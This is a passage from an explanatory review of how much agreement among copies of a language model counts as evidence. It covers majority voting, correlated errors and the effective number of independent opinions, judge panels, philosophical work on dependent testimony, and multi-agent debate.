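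Voting can also lower the chance of a correct answer on a particular question. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models. A vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama.

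To see how both can be true, suppose a model is asked three questions. On each of the first two, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often. On the third, the right answer is the most common, at 45%. Single samples are therefore right 28% of the time on average. A vote over a very large number of samples picks the most common answer, so it is always wrong on the first two questions and always right on the third, for an average of 33%. Voting lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on each of the first two questions but raises it by 55 points on the third. For a user who wants as many correct answers as possible, the average matters more than the number of questions on which accuracy fell.

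Bahuguna found that individual responses show little sign of doubt. Even when a sample of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most frequent answer, the model typically assigned its chosen letter odds of more than 700 million to one over the next most likely letter. Bahuguna infers that the model's reasoning has already committed it to an answer by the time it writes the letter, so its uncertainty shows only in the differences between responses. The probability of the final letter in a single response would therefore be a poor measure of a copy's posterior.

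Stronger models make fewer errors, but many of the remaining ones are consistent. Bahuguna summarises another group's tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, which the models answered correctly about 90% of the time. For 60% of the errors, the models' answers were at least 80% consistent across different wordings of the question. Out of 100 questions, that is about six consistent errors and at most 90 consistent correct answers, so a consistent answer would be wrong at least 6% of the time, compared with about 10% for all answers.

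### Does reasoning make the errors more alike?

Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that models make less varied mistakes when they reason at length before answering, even though the extra text gives samples more room to diverge. The study covers 74,944 samples, eight per question, from eight set-ups of open models on five sets of maths, science and general questions. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off while keeping the weights fixed.

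Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would be identical. Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons. It rose from 30% to 49% for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, and from 65% to 77% for Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond. Part of the increase could have come from comparing different questions, because a model that reasons gets only the harder ones wrong. But the chance still rose in all nine possible comparisons when Althoubi kept only questions on which the versions with and without reasoning had each made at least two errors.

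On its own, this would make voting less useful, but reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

Samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how often five open models gave each wrong answer to each question, then simulated votes as independent draws with those frequencies. The simulations reproduced almost all of the agreement among the real wrong votes. On Ding's data for GPT-4.1, they reproduced only 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The students wrote their own prompts,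 which may explain the difference, because a prompt that shifts the model towards one answer affects all 50 samples in that run.

### When agreement is useful evidence

Agreement between samples is good evidence when wrong answers would be unlikely to agree, which is more often true when there are many possible answers. Althoubi paired correct answers with incorrect ones and checked which had more agreement. On MATH-500, the correct answer had more agreement in 92% to 96% of pairs for the two Qwen3 models. On GPQA Diamond, it had more agreement in 61% to 80% of pairs across the eight set-ups, compared with 50% expected by chance.

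Lucky guesses explain part of this gap. One of the models, Gemma-3-12B, answered 39% of the four-option questions correctly. If it answered some questions reliably and picked at random on the rest, it answered only 18% reliably, and more than half of its correct answers were luck. Lucky and unlucky guesses can't be told apart from a model's output, so even a perfect measure of its confidence would have ranked only about 74% of the pairs correctly.

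The model also has to be accurate enough for agreement among its samples to suggest a correct answer. Bahuguna found that when at least three quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed, the vote was right 53% of the time, compared with 28% to 34% at lower levels of agreement. For Llama-3-8B, which was barely better than chance on these questions, the votes with the most agreement were right 29% of the time, slightly less often than the others.

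Giving more weight to confident responses doesn't seem to help. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to the response, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on every combination of model set-up and question set. In none of the 280 cases was weighting significantly better than a plain count, after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

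Agreement is more dependable as a guide to when to stop sampling. In a simulation on his own data, Ding stopped drawing samples once they reached a consensus. This used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Even when the consensus was wrong, the remaining samples would rarely have changed the answer.

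## How many independent opinions do many copies amount to?

A vote among copies of one model reduces sampling noise but leaves the mistakes the model tends to make. The effective number of opinions measures this limit as the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the group's correlated ones.

### Why there is a ceiling

Suppose n agents each estimate the same quantity. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves

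σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If k agents had independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This k is the effective number of opinions. It equals n when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, k rises towards 1/ρ as n grows but never reaches it. When ρ is 0.5, two agents amount to 1.33 independent ones, ten amount to 1.82, and a million amount to slightly less than 2.

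*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) credits the formula to Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. Pollsters need it because people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so a hundred of them are less informative than a hundred people from all over the country. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) likewise finds that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derives upper bounds on the precision of their combined information.

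### Where the correlation comes from

Copies of a model answer any one question independently, but they tend to get the same questions wrong, so their errors are correlated across questions. The size of this correlation depends on how much the model's error rate varies between questions.

Let p be the model's error rate on a particular question and m its average over all questions. Two copies are both wrong on that question with probability p², so over all questions they are both wrong with a probability equal to the average of p². If their errors were uncorrelated, this would be m². The difference between the two is the covariance of the copies' errors, and it is also the variance of p. Counting an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0, each copy's errors have variance m(1 − m), and therefore

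ρ = (variance of p) / (m(1 − m)).

For example, suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time on half the questions and 90% of the time on the other half. Its average error rate is 50%, and each question's error rate differs from that by 0.4, so the variance is 0.16. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives a ρ of 0.64. Two copies are both wrong 41% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if their errors were independent, and any number of copies amounts to at most about 1.6 independent opinions.

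ρ would be 0 for a model with the same error rate on every question, even if it was wrong half the time, and 1 for a model that never varied its answer to a question. Any number of copies of the second model would amount to one independent opinion.

The effective number describes averages, so it can be a poor guide to votes. With error rates of 10% and 40% instead of 10% and 90%, ρ is 0.12 and the ceiling is 8.3 opinions. But if each question has two options, a large enough vote is almost certain to be right on every question, which 8.3 independent voters couldn't achieve. With 10% and 90%, a large vote is right on half the questions, the same as a single copy, so the extra 0.6 of an opinion doesn't improve accuracy.

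Random guessing also raises the effective number. Suppose each copy in the 10% and 90% example answers by coin toss half the time. The error rates become 30% and 70%, ρ falls from 0.64 to 0.16, and the ceiling rises from 1.6 to 6.3. The coin tosses add no information, and a large vote is still right on only half the questions. A lower ρ therefore helps only if the individual answers stay about as accurate.

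### Measurements on copies of one model

Begin and colleagues measured ρ for copies that had no private observations. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, where the price of an answer serves as the group's probability for it. The errors of two truthful copies had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a copy answering alone.

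Adding copies made almost no difference. In markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 truthful copies, the effective number of independent opinions was 1.41, 1.45, 1.43 and 1.48 respectively, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%.

The traders could see the current price, but imitating one another can't fully explain the correlation. When Begin and colleagues ran copies separately, without a market, the correlation was still 0.59 for Llama. It was 0.61 for Qwen2.5, 0.68 for GLM-4 and 0.83 for Mistral, all models of similar size.

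Part of the correlation seems to come from preference training, a late stage in which many developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one marked as better. This stage comes after developers have trained the model to continue text and then to imitate example answers. Begin and colleagues compared versions of models saved before and after preference training.

| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
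|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B, Princeton version | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

The Princeton model started close to the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing keeps ρ low, as in the coin-toss example, so the first two rows are better evidence of the effect of preference training.

A model's ρ can rise without the model having learned new misconceptions. It may just give its most common answer to each question more consistently, which pushes its error rate on each question towards 0 or 1. Lowering the temperature has this effect. Llama's ρ was 0.54 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.85 at 0.3, while its accuracy changed by only two percentage points.

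Two copies of the 70B model were both wrong slightly less often after preference training, even though their errors were more correlated. The probability that both are wrong is m² + ρm(1 − m), so the figures in the table imply a fall from about 20% of questions to 18%. But agreement between the copies became weaker evidence that an answer was right. A second copy's agreement multiplied the odds that the answer was right by 1.3 before the training and by only 1.2 after it. If the copies' errors had been independent, agreement would have multiplied the odds by 2.1 before and 3.6 after.

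The figure of 1.4 may not apply to other models and questions. Apart from the 70B comparison, Begin and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all the questions had two options. TruthfulQA may also raise ρ, because it focuses on misconceptions that models can pick up from their training text. However, Ding found strong agreement on wrong answers among samples of GPT-4.1, which suggests that highly correlated errors aren't confined to small models.

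### Changing the prompt or the model

Giving copies different instructions can make them less alike. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and the effective number rose from 1.6 to 2.1. Accuracy rose from 70% to 73%, which is within the margin of error. Spreading the copies over a range of temperatures lowered ρ just as much, but accuracy fell by four percentage points, as one would expect if some copies were answering more randomly.

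Pairing models from different families lowered ρ further, to 0.40, compared with an average of 0.68 for two copies of the same model. That raises the ceiling from 1.5 opinions to 2.5.

Panels of models that grade other models' answers also amount to fewer independent opinions than they have members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges amounted to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judges amounted to 2.6, with more correlated errors within model families than across them, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) amounted to 3.5, and differences in model family, prompt style and training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors.

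The table applies the formula to each of these correlations. The tasks differ, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

| Agents | ρ | Worth of ten agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Judges from one family, *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Models from different families, Begin and colleagues | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Panel of nine judges, Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
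| Judges from different families, *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Panel of ten judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Different models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

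When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. Accurate models are not necessarily wrong together more often, because there are fewer questions that both get wrong. The questions they still miss may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong option. Some may have a mistake in the answer key, which would count two correct models as making the same error.

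The highest correlation between different models comes from a forecasting study. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro excluded questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. By the formula, the three forecasts are worth 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the formula's upper limit for any number of models with this correlation.

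This correlation is not comparable with the others, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose three perfect forecasters all correctly give various events a 30% chance. Each has an error of −0.7 when an event happens and 0.3 when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1 although none of them has made a mistake. The 0.77 therefore reflects both the models' shared faults and outcomes that nobody could have predicted. The models did share faults. All three overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the best of them had nearly twice the mean squared error of the site's human forecasters.

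### When does mixing models help?

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found large gains from diversity. They had teams of up to 16 agents, built from three small models, vote on seven sets of questions. Sixteen identical agents were right 65.3% of the time. Two agents with different models and different personas, meaning role descriptions in their prompts, were right 67.7% of the time. The best teams that varied only the personas reached 66.0%, the best that varied only the models 71.5%, and the best that varied both 76.9%.

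These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit of diversity itself. The score for identical agents is an average over the three models, so a mixed team can also gain by including a better-than-average model.

Yang and colleagues also estimated the number of separate lines of reasoning in a team from how much its members' written answers differed. On ARC, a set of science questions, adding personas to teams of identical agents raised this estimate about three times as much as mixing models did. But personas raised voting accuracy by only 0.2 points, while mixing models raised it by 2.5 points. Copies can evidently write different explanations and still make much the same mistakes.

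Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, are more sceptical about mixing models. They studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the value for independent errors, and the second is what correlation adds. This is the formula for two copies with equal error rates.

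Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. Their main comparison used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, rather than the models' written answers. The average ρ was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims classified as true for both models was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second kind of probe, ρ was also lower for different-family pairs, but the share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

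The formula shows why lower correlation helped so little. Among families with several models each, the correlation term fell from 4.9 to 3.8 percentage points with the first probe, while the other term, which depends only on the error rates, stayed at about 5 points. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so accuracy matters as well as family when choosing a second model to check the first.

These results don't contradict those of Yang and colleagues, because the baselines differ. Yang and colleagues compared mixed teams with copies of one model, while Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from different families with pairs of different models from one family, whose errors are already less alike than those of copies. In the experiments by Begin and colleagues, replacing copies with models from different families lowered ρ by 0.28, nearly three times the reduction that Gorbett and colleagues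 found. Mixing models can also improve a vote because wrong answers that scatter over several options tend to lose. But when two models judge whether a claim is true, there is only one wrong answer, so they give the same one whenever both are wrong.

Measuring ρ normally requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues show how to detect some shared errors without them. Suppose two models each judge the claims "this machine is faulty" and "this machine is sound" separately. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. When adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, it detected 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the questions.

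### Is one more concurring voice evidence?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and calls the followers intellectual "clones". A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing from hearing the followers too, however reliable the guru is.

The argument uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the novice already knows that X believes a hypothesis H, and now learns that Y believes it as well. This multiplies the odds of H by

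P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Y's agreement with X adds evidence for X's view only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower always agrees with X, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. The odds also stay the same if Y adopts X's view 80% of the time, whether or not it is true, because the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

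Whether a second copy with the same context meets this condition depends on what the listener knows. Someone who knew how often the model gives each answer to the prompt would learn nothing from another sample. But someone who has heard only one answer doesn't know how often the model would repeat it, so a second answer gives them some evidence.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of two-option questions and 10% of the time on the rest, and the listener can't tell which kind a given question is. A single answer has a 74% chance of being right. If a second copy agrees, the chance rises to 79%. Agreement from more copies can't raise it above 80%, the share of questions on which the model's usual answer is right. If two agents with the same 74% accuracy made independent errors, an answer they agreed on would have an 89% chance of being right.

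Jennifer Lackey replied to the philosophers' argument in a 2013 chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement*. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains her reply with a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer on a logic exam. Lackey argues that if Chad double-checks the answer, or first considers whether Beth is reliable, his agreement provides some support even though it depends on Beth. If he copies blindly, his agreement provides none, but Lackey thinks this is because copying blindly is irrational. If she is right, no special rule about dependent opinions is needed.

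Barnett answers with an example in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all say that a certain chicken is male, while one other person, who judges by head movements and is equally reliable, says that it is female. An outsider should consider male and female equally likely, because the millions of matching verdicts count as only one. Barnett's reason is that anyone who knew one of those verdicts could have predicted the rest. Copies with the same context resemble these millions of people, except that each copy may make random errors in applying the method.

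An opinion can be hard to predict and still add nothing, as Barnett shows with another version of the exam. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless the die lands on six, in which case Chad writes the opposite. Nobody can predict Chad's answer with certainty, and it is right more often than not if Beth is reliable. But it is worthless to someone who has seen Beth's answer, because the die has nothing to do with logic. Raising a model's sampling temperature can make its copies disagree more, much as the die does, by adding randomness unrelated to the question.

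Double-checking is different because whether Chad agrees then depends partly on whether Beth is right. Suppose Beth is right 80% of the time, and Chad corrects half of Beth's mistakes and introduces none. Chad always agrees when Beth is right but only half the time when Beth is wrong, so Chad's agreement doubles the odds that the answer is right from 4:1 to 8:1. This raises the probability from 80% to 89%. A copy that reads another copy's reasoning could do the same if it notices mistakes the first one missed.

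## Does discussion help copies that have seen the same evidence?

A vote uses only the copies' conclusions, so a copy that finds a mistake can't point it out to the others. Multi-agent debate lets the copies read each other's work. Each copy first answers the question alone, then answers it again after reading the other copies' latest responses. This can continue for several rounds, after which a vote among the final answers usually decides the result. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed a version in 2023 that researchers still use as a standard comparison.

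Copies that start from the same prompt have no private observations to report. If debate helps them, it must be because reading another copy's reasoning improves their own.

### Beliefs as counts

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) use a simple model of debate in *Debate or Vote*. Each copy's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the copy gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, the copy adds one to the matching count for each answer it read, including its own.

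Suppose three copies each start with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 2/3. They answer independently and then read all three answers.

| Right answers among the three | How often this happens | New counts (right, wrong) | New probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2, 4 | 33% |
| 1 | 22% | 3, 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 4, 2 | 67% |
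| 3 | 30% | 5, 1 | 83% |

The average of the new probabilities, weighted by how often each row happens, is 67%, the same as where the copies started. Each later round also leaves the average unchanged, so the probability of the right answer has the martingale property. Some debates move towards the right answer and others away from it, but the copies get no more accurate on average.

In this example, discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate. A majority of the three copies is right 74.1% of the time before they read each other's answers and 72.4% after one round. The average copy is as accurate as before, but all three have now read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

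Real evidence, by contrast, would raise the probability of the truth on average. If the machine with a 20% prior really is faulty, one test raises the probability of a fault to 41% on average. If the machine is sound, the probability that it is sound rises from 80% to 85% on average. A Bayesian who doesn't know the truth expects no change on average, but someone who does know it should expect the evidence to move the Bayesian towards it. Choi and colleagues track the probability of the right answer, so their average should rise when evidence arrives and stay level when none does.

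The copies in the model still change their minds because they treat each other's answers as new observations. Their total counts grow from 3 to 6 to 9, which makes their beliefs harder to change, as if they had learned something. An ideal reasoner who already knew the counts would ignore the answers.

The theorem requires each copy's probability of giving the right answer to equal the average among the copies it reads, including itself. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition, since they start with equal counts and always add the same numbers. Three copies in a line, where the two at the ends don't read each other, may stop meeting it after one round. Discussion doesn't necessarily help when the condition fails. If a copy at 50% and a copy at 80% read each other, the first copy's probability will rise on average, but the second's will fall. Choi and colleagues show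 that when copies start with different beliefs but equal total counts, and all read one another, their average belief still stays level.

A more important assumption is that every answer adds one to a count, whatever reasoning comes with it. If one copy writes that 8,051 is 83 × 97 and another says it found no small divisors, the two responses count equally in the model.

### Five copies on seven sets of questions

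Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting for five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama 3.1 8B. The seven sets of questions covered arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and judgements about which of two responses is better. They tried debates of two, three or five rounds in which each copy read all the others' responses, each read only some, or a central copy combined them. The table gives average accuracy, and for debate it shows the best result from any form.

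| Model | One copy alone | Best debate | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 70% | 72% |

The vote on the debaters' first answers did better on average than the debate, and it took less compute because it needed no discussion. A study that compared debate only with a single copy would have reported a clear gain from debate.

For Qwen, voting's advantage over debate comes from mathematics. When every copy read all the others' answers for two rounds, debate scored 76% on arithmetic, compared with 99% for voting. On the five test sets other than arithmetic and school maths, this form of debate won four and tied one, leading by about one percentage point on average. For Llama, voting won on five of the seven sets. Voting and debate also performed about equally well in tests on a larger Qwen model and on GPT-4.

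The copies' average accuracy mostly stayed level from one round of debate to the next, as the count model predicts, but there were exceptions. Qwen's average fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds of debate on formal logic. On arithmetic, a single Qwen copy was right 81% of the time, but the average was 54% in the first round of debate and stayed level only after that. Reading other responses seems to have lowered accuracy in a way that the count model doesn't explain.

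Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a different model that allows for such a fall. Suppose that in each round, a wrong copy becomes right with probability a, and a right copy becomes wrong with probability b. Average accuracy then moves towards

a / (a + b).

Suppose that in each round of discussion, a wrong copy has a 20% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right copy has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves toward 67%. Copies that start at 50% improve, while copies that start at 80% drop to 76% after one round and keep falling. The same switching rates can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

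Choi and colleagues also found that whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program reads the final answers. On school maths, debate scored 75% and voting 67% with the extraction method from Du and colleagues' work. When the copies had to write their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%. Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may therefore reflect answers the program failed to read.

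Copies did produce right answers during debates. When Choi and colleagues froze each copy's answer as soon as it was right, Qwen's average accuracy rose to as much as 84%, but this method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. A practical rule, under which copies kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, reached about 76%, just below the vote. To gain more, copies need some way to tell which answers to keep.

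### Responses that carry more weight

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reached a more favourable conclusion about debate. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, restate the argument. In this model, some underlying idea, such as a way of understanding the problem, generates each response. A copy that reads the responses weighs each possible idea by

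prior × fit with the question × fit with every response,

where "fit" means the probability of that text if the idea is the one behind it. One response can now outweigh several others. Suppose four copies give wrong responses, each twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one. Together they favour the wrong idea by 16 to 1. If the fifth response favours the right idea by 100 to 1, the right idea comes out ahead by about 6 to 1, although it would lose a vote by four to one. The factors of 8,051 are this kind of response, since any copy can multiply them and check.

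Hu and colleagues assume that at least one first response fits the true idea better than it fits any other idea. Yoa and colleagues call such a response a correct seed. Hu and colleagues prove that the copies' expected accuracy in the next round is higher if they read a response that strongly fits the true idea than if they don't. They also prove that, under further conditions, the debate's final result is more accurate than a vote on the first answers.

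The first result compares a debate that contains a good response with one that doesn't, so it doesn't show that accuracy rises from round to round. The model also multiplies the probabilities of the responses as if they were independent given the idea. If four copies repeat the same tempting error, a reader who follows this rule counts it as four separate pieces of evidence. *MoLaCE* (2025) likewise concludes that debate can strengthen right answers when responses are diverse but entrench shared misconceptions when they are correlated.

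Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add reasoning to the count model more directly. After reading the responses, each copy examines them and adds further counts based on its own critique. Expected belief in the right answer then changes by

δ / (old total + counts added),

where δ is how much more the critique adds to the right answer than it would if it merely matched the copy's current belief. In the example with three copies, suppose each critique adds one count and gives the right answer 0.8 of it on average. Then δ is 0.8 − 0.67 = 0.13, and the expected probability rises from 66.7% to 68.6%. If δ is zero, the path is level again, and if copies tend to be persuaded by bad arguments, δ is negative. Even with a steady advantage, the gain shrinks each round because the totals keep growing. The copies' answers also become more alike, which makes the final vote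 less useful.

Liu and colleagues then trained models to critique better. They showed a model two of its own solutions to a maths problem, often with different answers, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer after reading both. The table gives the average accuracy of five copies of Qwen3-8B on four sets of maths problems, with one round of debate. Both versions of the model were trained to solve problems, but only the second was also trained to debate.

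| Training | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems alone | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Solving problems and debating | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate hurt the first version slightly and helped the second by 4.9 points. Debate added no new evidence about the problems, but training had made the copies better at telling a sound solution from a flawed one. The comparison doesn't show that debate is the best use of the extra computation, because the vote before debate used only half as many responses. Without debate, votes over larger samples from the second version averaged 65.0%, though most of them used 32 responses.

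Copies can also attach a confidence score to each answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models to give scores from 0 to 10 that match how often they are right, and to take other copies' scores into account. In the count model, answers with higher scores add more to the counts. Suppose right answers in the three-copy example add 2 and wrong answers add 1. The expected probability of the right answer then rises from 67% to 74% in one round. If the copies are more confident when they are wrong, so that wrong answers add 2 and right answers add 1, it falls to 59%.

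Confidence therefore helps only if it tracks accuracy, which it doesn't reliably do in untrained models. Althoubi found no significant benefit from weighting ordinary votes by confidence. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and voting on six sets of questions.

One of those methods samples more first answers than the debate needs and keeps the most varied subset, so that the right answer is more likely to be present. The proof that this helps assumes that greater variety never lowers the chance of success. But greater variety can lower the share of right answers. If seven of ten first answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the five most varied answers include only two right ones. The copies then need to recognise the right answer on its merits, because it no longer has a majority.

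Yoa and colleagues reduce computation by holding a discussion only when it seems likely to help. One copy answers first and consults another only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest doubt. They prove that this improves accuracy if the copies it consults often have a correct seed, if reading a seed helps, and if the exchange does no harm otherwise. The method also needs the model's doubt to show in those probabilities. Bahuguna's results suggest that it doesn't always, since individual samples often showed almost no doubt about answers that other samples contradicted.

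### Can messages contain more than the context?

Better critique can improve what copies do with the evidence, but their messages can't add to it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, derives this limit from the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context, and M the messages that copies write from it. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y someone loses by learning C. The inequality states that

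I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

For example, suppose C is a test result for the machine, and a copy passes it on correctly 90% of the time. A flag in the test multiplies the odds of a fault by 4. A message that reports a flag multiplies them by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, because some of these messages misreport a clear result. From a prior of 20%, someone who reads the message should reach 42%, while someone who sees the flag directly should reach 50%.

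A single agent with the whole context could write the same messages itself and decide as the team does, so its best possible error rate is no higher than the team's. This assumes that one agent can hold the whole context and make full use of it. The inequality implies that the messages contain no more information than the full context, but they could still contain more than the part of it that a model actually uses.

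Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several linked facts. They gave one copy and various teams the same total allowance of thinking tokens, the tokens a model may spend on reasoning before it answers. In the debates, two copies answered, criticised each other's answers, and left the decision to a third call. These are averages over four models and two sets of questions:

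| Thinking tokens allowed | One copy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 37% |
| 500 | 39% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 42% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 42% |

On average, debate clearly beat a single copy only when the limit was 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The one exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored three to five points higher with debate than alone at every limit on the harder set of questions. But the Gemini models often stopped thinking well before the limit when working alone, so the single copy may have done less reasoning than the team.

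When 30% of the tokens in the text were replaced at random, a single copy still did better than a team that worked through the question in steps. At 70%, the team did better. The team had no extra information, so it must have made better use of the text that remained. The single copy stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were added.

### What PACE adds

To allow a fair comparison with voting, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates in *PACE* how many ordinary samples cost the same as a debate. If K copies talk for T rounds and each reads the others' latest responses, the number is

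KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the response's share of the tokens in one sample. For five copies, three rounds and an r of 1/2, a fair comparison is a vote of 35 samples rather than 5.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. A team of agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these leads disappeared when the team was compared with repeated sampling instead. Six of the nine studies set out to check claims about teams sceptically, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

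In a new experiment in *PACE*, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They scored 56.7%, compared with 58.1% for voting with the same number of tokens, though the uncertainty is large enough that debate could be up to 3.5 points better. After debating, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, whereas five independent answers did so for only 2.4%. Unanimous agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct after a debate than before one.

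Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then replaced each message with one about a different question. Accuracy was 55.0%, 1.7 points lower than with the real messages. The content of the discussion made little difference, at least for this small model.

*PACE* identifies three conditions under which communication could help more. The first is using different models whose errors are less alike, instead of copies of one model. The second is an outside check, such as a program that tests code. If the check blocks most changes from right to wrong, b becomes small and the level a / (a + b) approaches 100%.

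The third condition is that the evidence is split between the copies. Tran and Kiela's premise then doesn't hold, because no single copy has the whole context. The separate pieces needn't be useful alone, as with the two coins, as long as together they add something to what the copies share.

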